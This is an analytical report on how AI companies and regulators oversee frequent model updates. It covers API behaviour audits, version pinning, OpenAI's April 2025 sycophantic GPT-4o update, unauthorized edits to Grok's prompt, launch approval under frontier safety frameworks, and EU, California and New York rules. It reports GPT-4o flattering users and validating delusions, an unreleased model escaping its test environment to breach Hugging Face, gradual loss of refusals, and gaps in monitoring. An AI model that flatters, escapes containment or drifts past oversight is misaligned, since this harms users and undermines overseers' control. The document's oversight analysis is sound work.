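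Newer methods make these comparisons more practical. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the service, and *API-TAIL* (2026) avoids generating reference answers for each audit prompt. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of prompts for every service and accumulates evidence over time.

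These tests can also catch faults that a signature wouldn't, because a server can load exactly the approved weights and still give bad answers. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

But the tests don't show what changed or whether anyone approved it. New hardware or new weights can set them off. A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send stored answers. The cheapest method also can't be used if a provider stops reporting log probabilities, and only 23% of the services that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could reach through one large gateway reported them. A model like Composer would normally set off an alarm every five hours. Outsiders would learn something useful only if the developer published a log of its updates, because they could then look for changes missing from it.

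### Fixed versions, and a gate held by the customer

Many customers try to avoid unexpected changes by pinning a version, which means requesting a dated or otherwise fixed model instead of the latest one. All nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study offered some kind of versioned name, but only five documented one that customers could pin. Other names are aliases that companies redirect to different models over time. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months.

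Users who rely on a pinned name have to trust the company to keep the model behind it unchanged. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to verify that the weights, system prompt and safety filters behind a name had stayed the same. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, comes closest to offering one, because it identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. None of the seven companies that also ran a chatbot disclosed which exact version its chatbot used.

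Providers eventually retire pinned versions. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon listed it until September. Customers who stay on an old version also miss later safety fixes. A company that trains on-policy can't learn much from their usage, so it has a reason to keep the pinning period short.

Chishti and colleagues propose that customers control their own approval gate. A customer writes down what the model must do, then groups its tests by risk, and adopts an update only if every group meets its threshold. In their example, 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured data must have the right format, and no code may violate the security rules. The separate thresholds serve the same purpose as the data slices in Google's Evaluator.

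The proposal has had only a small exploratory trial. Researchers ran 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models, three to five times each, through the ordinary web interface. They found several differences that could break a customer's software, such as a model adding explanations when the prompt asked only for code. One database function passed all its tests on Sonnet 4 one day and failed a test the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. Chance could also explain the failure. A model that writes a correct function 90% of the time would still pass five runs in a row 59% of the time, so a few runs aren't enough to tell a new fault from an old one.

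Nobody in the trial used the gate to block an update to a working product. A customer can do that only if she can stay on an older version or switch to another supplier. Cursor's Auto setting gives a programmer neither option, and Cursor can replace the weights before she has finished testing them.

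## Who signs off on updates inside AI companies

Customers who can't refuse an update have to rely on whoever approves it inside the company, and companies seldom describe how they decide. The fullest public account came from OpenAI after a bad update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. For each update, engineers often tested many small post-training changes separately, then combined them in one version and evaluated that version for launch.

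In April, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's model to make better use of users' feedback, memory and more recent data. Among other changes, engineers added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

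OpenAI reviewed the new version in four main ways.

| Review | What it examined | What it found in April 2025 | Could it block the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good | OpenAI doesn't say |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers thought its behaviour was slightly off | No, as it turned out |
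| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure | Yes |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like it | OpenAI doesn't say |

OpenAI's A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which engineers had just used to train the model. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in the test for the same reason it did in training. A careful approver would have asked for a measure that the training didn't reward. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

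The testers' doubts were the best warning OpenAI had, but they were vague. Nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. The update had good scores, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

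OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched early usage over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that there was a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the answers people reported. When one user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

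This was also a silent update. OpenAI hadn't announced it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### Who could have said no?

OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout and gives no name or job title for whoever approved the launch. The only evaluations it says could block a launch are the safety evaluations, which covered other problems. The expert testers could report a concern but couldn't stop the release.

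In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who had been accountable for authorising the update. That November, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times that the doubts came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and that people in the A/B test had been more likely to come back daily to the new version. No public account appears to name the person who weighed the team's doubts against the test result.

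OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would formally treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its other evaluations.
- In some cases it would first offer a new version to volunteers.
- It would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

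The first promise matters most for separation of duties, because someone now has to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. But OpenAI didn't say who, or whether that person would be independent of the team that wants to launch. If the person who overruled the testers in April also gives the new approval, the requirement adds little more than paperwork.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well OpenAI has kept these promises. Georgetown Law found that three months later the company had published only summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone to verify them. The best evidence would be a launch that OpenAI blocked because of a tester's doubts, but it doesn't appear to have described one. The outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 could help, since they include a review of its alignment tests.

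### Grok's prompt, and a control that somebody evaded

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on X to people who had asked about other things. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. California time on 14 May. The change instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political subject. According to xAI, it broke company policies and bypassed the review process for prompts.

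It was at least the second such case that year. In February, users had found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone.

No weights changed in either case. Once people knew where to look, they could read the offending instruction and delete it.

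At OpenAI, the review worked as designed. Testers examined the model and reported their doubts to someone with the authority to approve the update, who made the wrong decision by approving it. Better access controls would have made no difference, because nobody bypassed them. OpenAI needed someone who could block the update because of the testers' doubts.

xAI already had a rule requiring review, but an employee could evidently change the live prompt without it. Giving the reviewers more authority wouldn't have helped, since they never saw the change. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock, and add checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without review. The last of these is the real fix. It corresponds to Google's Binary Authorization, in which the servers themselves refuse software that lacks a valid approval.

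A company can lack both an independent approver and a technical control that keeps unapproved checkpoints off its servers. If it appoints an independent approver but doesn't add the control, an engineer can still ship a checkpoint that the approver refused. With the control alone, a chief executive in a hurry can still approve a checkpoint and have it deployed.

### Who decides under the published policies

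OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for catastrophic risks. The latest versions appear to be OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
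| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company | Internal experts, who write a risk report and collect feedback on it | Not named |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Who can overrule them | The board of directors | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve in one situation | Not stated |
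| Who can check from outside | Third parties, when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | A yearly reviewer of procedure; reviewers of some risk reports | External parties, where Google DeepMind thinks it appropriate |

OpenAI's advisory group reviews the test results and safeguards for each release that the framework covers, then sends a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate. Under the framework, the group can't "filibuster", meaning that the chief executive can decide without it. The chief executive or delegate also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year at a time, so a member who keeps objecting might not be reappointed.

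The board's safety committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. This is a check on the chief executive, but it comes after the decision and depends on directors finding out in time.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must both approve each risk report. They then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway. This extra check is sensible because any company under competitive pressure will find that argument attractive. The policy's rules on approval don't cover what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

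The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and receives reports that someone has broken it. Anthropic partly makes up for this by letting staff report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. The yearly outside review covers whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether its decisions were good. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, according to the version history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026).

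Google DeepMind's policy has the least detail on this subject. Its governance section is a single paragraph, which promises clearly defined responsibilities without naming who has them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, calls the section thin and finds limited external accountability. Google's staff may know whose approval they need, but outsiders can't check whether the approver is independent of the team that trained the model.

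None of these policies would clearly have stopped the GPT-4o update, because they deal with much larger harms. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nine days before the release began, OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the framework's categories and left it to other rules. Companies therefore approve ordinary changes in a chatbot's behaviour through launch procedures that they mostly don't publish.

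### Which updates trigger a new assessment

A policy's approvers can review an update only if it reaches them. OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that its existing safeguards don't address. This includes every new frontier model and any incremental update that brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. If OpenAI has already placed a model below the first danger level, a fine-tuned version of it ordinarily needs no further safety measures.

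Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than for each release. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed. If Anthropic ran a training loop at Composer's pace, it would produce about 440 to 880 new checkpoints between regular reports.

Google DeepMind's rule comes closest to covering an update loop. When a round of post-training ends, staff check "various checkpoints" for new abilities or large improvements over the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. They look at general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size, and may also run short versions of the tests for dangerous abilities. A full assessment follows if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for releasing it. But in a loop like Composer's, a round of post-training has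 no obvious end, and "various" leaves open what share of checkpoints staff must check.

| Update | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, much more capable model | Assessment before release | Separate risk analysis on release | Full assessment before general release |
| Routine post-training with small gains | Probably none | Probably none until the next report | Short check on some checkpoints |
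| One rolling checkpoint | Probably none | Probably none until the next report | Unclear |
| Same abilities, fewer refusals | Review of safeguards if staff notice | Probably none until the next report | Possible review after release |

These answers are inferences from the policies' wording. The companies may test far more than they promise, and the GPT-4o account shows that OpenAI's ordinary updates go through some kind of review.

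Small gains in a dangerous ability such as hacking can also add up over many updates, even if none of them looks unexpectedly significant. Google DeepMind's rule should catch this because it compares each version with the last fully assessed checkpoint. Anthropic's comparison with models it has already analysed should work similarly. OpenAI's rule for incremental updates could miss it, but its broader test, whether the release might plausibly reach a dangerous level, could still apply if someone was tracking the total gain.

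All three companies look mainly for increases in capability. The update loop is more likely to cause a gradual loss of refusals, which leaves the model's capabilities unchanged. OpenAI has committed to reviewing its safeguards if it finds evidence that they aren't working, but someone has to measure refusals to find that evidence.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had more numerical rules than its later ones. It required evaluations every three months and tests with a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to give warning well before further training made a model dangerous. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and hadn't designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work.

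A fixed interval between full assessments is useful for a model that keeps learning, because it applies however small each update is and nobody has to judge whether a change was significant. Six months is far too long for a five-hour loop, but a developer could set the limit in updates instead, for example by requiring a full assessment at least every 430 updates. The regular risk reports preserve some of this benefit, although the company's wording leaves it considerable freedom in how deeply it tests each model.

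### Who may touch the weights

For models above its first danger level, OpenAI's framework explicitly requires the company to apply separation of duties when limiting access to systems and data. Several people should approve changes to critical infrastructure, and the company must keep records of changes and be able to reverse them. OpenAI doesn't say whether a retrained checkpoint or an edited reward function counts as such a change. If they do, the framework already requires something close to the approval gates that an update loop needs.

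Google DeepMind recommends measures against insiders for several kinds of dangerous model, including special teams to detect them and reviews of training data for tampering. For models that substantially speed up AI research, it recommends stronger controls that prevent "unilateral access". These levels are recommendations, and the company may accept weaker security if other developers do not protect similar models any better.

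In 2024 Anthropic described plans to require code review for production systems and approval from several people for access to model weights, though it called these descriptions non-binding. In May 2025 it changed a footnote so that its security standard for the models then approaching release no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Its current policy includes a more ambitious plan to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by staff, by other AI systems and in training itself. This would help find an insider who had changed a filter or reward.

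The same policy recommends that developers of very advanced models restrict even their chief executive's ability to bypass the rules on how employees use those models. Anthropic lists this among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to following unilaterally. Still, few company documents state so plainly that a chief executive can be an insider threat.

### What the companies have done in practice

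The strongest evidence that one of these policies can delay a company's work comes from August 2026. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, the Preparedness Framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety.

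OpenAI therefore gave up something valuable under a rule it had written in advance. It did not pause all development, but it began the pause while the evidence was still preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

But it also emerged in those weeks that another unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Constantin, OpenAI hadn't been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that applies only to dangerous models fails when the company misjudges which models are dangerous, and the triggers for reassessing an update have the same weakness.

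OpenAI now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and should raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20% more computing. If OpenAI ran an update loop on such a model, an alert within that time could stop a five-hour cycle before the new checkpoint shipped. The monitoring would more easily catch a model that was attacking a server than one that had become slightly more flattering.

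It is less clear who now prepares the evidence for these decisions. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff within existing teams are responsible for separate subjects.

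That arrangement could work well, since a cybersecurity expert probably judges cyber risks better than a generalist. For separation of duties, it matters most whether those staff answer to anyone whose success depends on shipping the model. Reporting to a head of safety is reassuring if that person can refuse a launch. Under the published framework, the chief executive or a delegate still makes the final decision.

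OpenAI also announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, much of which dates from 2023. It doesn't appear to have published a replacement yet. The rewrite would be a good opportunity to say who approves routine updates.

### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models before release and looked stronger than any of these policies. Its members from Microsoft didn't work for OpenAI's chief executive, so the board was more independent than OpenAI's advisory group, although both companies stood to gain from a quick release.

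In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Kevin Roose reported this in The New York Times in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had included an early version and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

OpenAI's directors weren't told either. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that one of them heard about it from an employee in a hallway after a board meeting. Hagey also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told directors that the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, a director, asked for the records, she found that it had approved only one.

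These accounts rely partly on people who had fallen out with the company's leadership, but Microsoft's confirmation supports the central claim about India. The failure resembles the one at xAI because the release went ahead without reaching the people who were supposed to approve it. Microsoft had a copy of the model and its own servers, so it had no technical need for the board's approval. If those servers had required the board's digital signature before loading any version of GPT-4, someone would at least have had to disable the check deliberately.

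The episode also shows that a right of appeal is weak if it depends on directors happening to hear about a decision. The system that records approvals could automatically notify directors whenever a model goes into service without approval or an executive overrules an objection.

Neither company appears to have published a list of the joint board's decisions, so the public doesn't know how often the board refused a release or asked for changes.

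### One accountable owner, or an independent veto?

Some companies prefer to make one person responsible for each launch. That person knows the product, can weigh a small risk against a large benefit, and can't blame a committee afterwards. Reviewers whose only power is to refuse may refuse too often, because people will blame them for allowing a harmful release but rarely for delaying a useful one.

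An owner can also act fast. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI changed the prompt the same day it recognised the problem and began the rollback the next day. If it had needed a committee's consent on a Sunday night, millions of people would have kept using the faulty version until the committee agreed.

Being able to repair a launch quickly doesn't justify letting one person approve it. An owner whose success depends on growth will find it hard to give a tester's unease as much weight as a chart showing that users like the product. In April 2025, OpenAI had plenty of quantitative evidence in favour of launching and one important piece of qualitative evidence against it. An independent approver could have asked for a sycophancy test before deciding.

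With a major update every ten weeks, a one-week hold would have made users wait only about 10% longer. A week would probably have been long enough to find the problem, since staff recognised it after two days of real use. A trial with volunteers might have revealed it just as quickly while exposing far fewer people.

In a five-hour loop, the veto would apply to changes in the reward, the filters and the tests. The decision to train GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings was one such change. An approver could have noticed that the A/B test would count the same ratings, and insisted on a different measure before training began.

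A veto based on a feeling is hard to answer, so it needs limits. The company could require the approver to write down what seems wrong and which test would settle it, and the veto could lapse after a week unless the test results support it. If the owner still disagrees, a board committee should decide, because sending the dispute to the chief executive would restore the arrangement that the veto was meant to change.

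One person can keep the power to stop a model, as the imaginary assistant's duty officer does, because an unnecessary rollback usually does less harm than a delayed one. OpenAI's emergency prompt change is a less obvious case. OpenAI wrote the new instruction late at night to fix an urgent problem in a product with 500 million weekly users, and someone could have used the same excuse to make a Grok-style change. A prompt is short enough for a second person to read in a few minutes. If nobody is available, the company can allow a recorded emergency bypass, as Google does.

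An approver who can veto updates should answer to the board, as should whoever approves the imaginary assistant's plan. None of the three companies' policies gives someone who answers to the board a veto over routine updates.

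## Which updates need a fresh decision under law and public commitments

Outside rules can apply to routine updates even if a company's own policy doesn't cover them. The largest developers face four sets of rules: the EU's rules for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026.

To compare the laws and commitments, suppose a company launches a coding model on 1 January 2027 and updates its weights 1,750 times that year. The model is powerful enough and the company large enough for all the rules to apply, and the company has signed both the accord and the EU's voluntary code. At launch, the model scores 40% on a test of hacking ability and complies with 1% of malicious requests. Each update raises the score by 0.02 percentage points and the compliance rate by 0.01 percentage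 points.

Nobody would notice such a change in a single update. But by the end of the year, the model scores 75% and complies with 18.5% of malicious requests. The company's experts would call the change material once compliance reached 3%, which happens at update 200, about six weeks after launch.

### The EU treats every version as the same model

The EU AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter rules for the most advanced ones, which it calls models "with systemic risk". A model normally falls into the stricter group once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps.

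Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and whatever its provider does to it later "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". All 1,750 versions in the example therefore count as one model. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

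Even if every version counts as the same model, the provider has to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including after launch. The Commission expects thorough checks at regular intervals and "before key decisions".

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies that deadline to those models for their whole lifecycle. A company could therefore keep retraining a model from early 2025 and still have the 2027 deadline, even if the current version barely resembled the original.

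Small updates do count together toward the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. If a smaller model took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and each update takes another 10<sup>21</sup>, the total reaches the threshold after 1,000 updates, or about seven months. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross it, so a company with a fixed update schedule might have to give notice near the start of that period. But a model crosses this threshold only once, and the compute total doesn't measure whether the model has become more willing to help hackers. The model in the main example is already above the threshold at launch.

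### Retraining another company's model

The Commission uses a different test when one company modifies another's model. The modifying company becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, a change counts as significant when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, the one-third test never applies to the original provider.

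An update loop could run for years without reaching that figure. If the original model took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and each update takes 10<sup>21</sup>, the company would need 10,000 updates, or nearly six years, even if the updates are counted together. The guidelines refer to "the modification" and don't specify whether a series of small updates is one modification or many. If each counts separately, no update of this size would come close to the figure.

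The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still find that a long series of small updates had significantly changed the model. A company that tracks only its computing use would have no warning of such a finding. When the company becomes a provider, its duties cover only the modification, but it also takes on the systemic-risk duties if the original model was classed as posing systemic risk.

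It can be unclear which company has modified a model. The Commission says that when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding this. A developer that trains and stores a hundred tailored versions for its customers would therefore probably remain responsible for them.

### What the Code of Practice requires before an update ships

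*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's duties for systemic-risk models into specific steps. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must obey the Act whether or not they sign. According to an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta declined to sign. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to recall a model.

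Before launch, a signatory writes a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. The report explains why the model's risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. It also outlines the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. This resembles a plan approved in advance, but the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report.

Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification "has been materially undermined". One example is further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities or propensities. If the cause is "a deliberate change to a model", the company must complete the updated report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It must then give the AI Office access to the report within five business days of confirming it.

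The company compares each update with the model that the existing report justified, so small changes add up. In the example, the company should withhold update 200 and assess it. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, although the company can reuse earlier work that is still valid. A four-week pause would prevent about 134 of the loop's updates.

Whether the drift counts as a deliberate change is debatable. The company chose to run every update, but nobody intended to weaken the model's refusals. If the change wasn't deliberate, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" to update its report after noticing the problem, and it could keep releasing new versions in the meantime unless it judged the risk unacceptable. Treating the drift as deliberate seems better to me, because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and a company that trains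 on its users' reactions can foresee that refusals may weaken.

The company also has to notice the change. The Code requires lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that the company sets by time, training compute or other measures. The company will find the problem at update 200 if it tests refusals every 100 updates, but may miss it until the next regular report if it tests only hacking ability.

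For a company's most capable models, that report is due at least every six months, which is about update 875 in the example. By then the model would comply with 9.75% of malicious requests. The company can skip the report if the model hasn't changed, if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if a more capable model will replace it within a month.

### The reference model works like an anchor

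A version qualifies as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions when compared with the reference model. First, the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause a systemic harm. Second, its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher, ignoring a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Third, no known differences, including in its propensities or safeguards, could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

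This status excuses the company from the six-monthly report and from outside evaluation. But a new reference model must have completed a full assessment, and the AI Office must have its report. The company therefore can't use update 100 as the reference for update 200, and then update 200 as the reference for update 300, unless it fully assesses both reference models. This rule guards against bio-creep, in which small declines in safety add up as each new reference replaces the last.

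The word "known" leaves a gap. If a model becomes more willing to help attackers without becoming more capable, its benchmark scores may stay the same. A company that never measures refusals won't know about the change and could honestly believe that the new version still qualifies.

The Code also bars signatories from training on outside evaluators' test sessions without the evaluators' express permission, which is a useful safeguard for models that learn from their users. A company that keeps training a deployed model would need to filter those sessions out before each training step.

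### Does the Code separate the trainer from the approver?

Measure 8.1 of the Code comes closest to requiring separation of duties. A company can satisfy it by making executives, such as the head of research or product, responsible for managing the risks their work creates. At least one other executive supports and monitors this risk management, conducts risk assessments, and "must not also be responsible for" research, product development or other core business that may create systemic risk. A board committee or another independent body oversees the arrangement, and an audit function checks whether it is adequate. Smaller companies can use a simpler version.

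The separate executive has to monitor the risks but doesn't necessarily have a veto. In the example, she could report that compliance had reached 3% and the head of research could still decide that the risk was acceptable. The company has to describe in the Model Report how it decided to proceed, so the AI Office might learn of the disagreement. The office would be better placed to investigate the update afterwards than to stop it beforehand.

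The Code's definition of insider threats includes senior managers and AI systems, and its security measures include background checks and searches of training data for tampering. None of these measures requires a second person to approve a change to the weights or the reward function, so a company could follow the Code and still let one engineer edit the reward function alone.

### California's SB 53

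SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, notes that the report can appear at the same time as the model, so the developer doesn't have to wait for anyone outside the company to read it.

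Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a framework and follow it. Mayer Brown's list of what the framework must cover includes:

- how the company assesses risks and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model;
- its internal governance practices;
- how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

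The last item would cover tampering with a checkpoint before it ships. But the company designs its own governance, so a framework that let the head of research approve her own team's updates might be unwise but still comply with this part of the law.

In the example, the company has to publish a report at launch. Whether it must publish another depends on how it interprets "substantially modified". If it compares each version with the one before, none of the 1,750 updates will qualify. If it compares each version with the last one it reported on, update 200 probably will. Treating every change to the weights as substantial would produce nearly five reports a day, too many for anyone to read.

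The law also focuses on catastrophic risk, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A model that often gives minor help to petty hackers might fall outside that definition, even if its refusals have changed a lot.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, and it will apply from 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely following SB 53 in many respects. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It also requires a transparency report before or when a developer deploys a substantially modified version.

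The final RAISE Act largely lets the developer decide what "substantially modified" means. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a large developer's framework addresses when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". This is better than deciding case by case, because the public can read and criticise the company's rule. But a company might count a version as substantially modified only when it gets a new name, in which case a training loop could run all year without a second transparency report.

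Companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, don't count as frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A company that retrains another developer's weights does more than that, so it can't assume it is excluded.

New York will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. At the example's pace, about 14 updates would ship in 72 hours and 72 in 15 days. Neither deadline would stop the loop, so someone at the company would have to decide whether to suspend it.

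### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration uses for AI. The text is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
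- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure the company fixes problems.

None of these layers depends on a model being new or substantially modified, so the monitoring should continue through every update. But the accord doesn't require the company to stop at any point and decide whether to release another version. In the example, the internal team might report the rise in harmful compliance at update 200, and the board committee would then have to ensure that someone corrected it. The committee could insist on a veto over updates, but the accord doesn't specifically give it one.

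*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor who began on 1 January and took six months would report on a model that had changed 875 times since the audit started.

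The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that the measures might eventually become law. For now, a company that misses a deadline might face embarrassment or political pressure, but the accord imposes no fine.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define an independent auditor or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when a firm assesses safety controls it helped to design (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells this kind of audit and could gain business from stricter rules, but her objection is sound. A company could also give its auditor such a narrow task that a favourable report would mean little. For example, an auditor who checked only whether the tests ran on time could approve the process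 without noticing that none of them measured refusals.

SpaceX, one of the six companies, owns Cursor, so the accord could cover Composer if SpaceX considers it a frontier model. Its new internal standards would be a natural place to require a second person's approval for changes to a reward or a data filter.

### When each set of rules would require a decision

| Rules | Decision in the example | How small changes could escape | Separation of trainer and approver |
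|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, for another company's model | No clear point | The company may count each update separately | No rule in the guidelines |
| EU Code of Practice | Full assessment at update 200; regular report by about update 875 | The company may not measure refusals between reports | A separate executive monitors risks, without a required veto |
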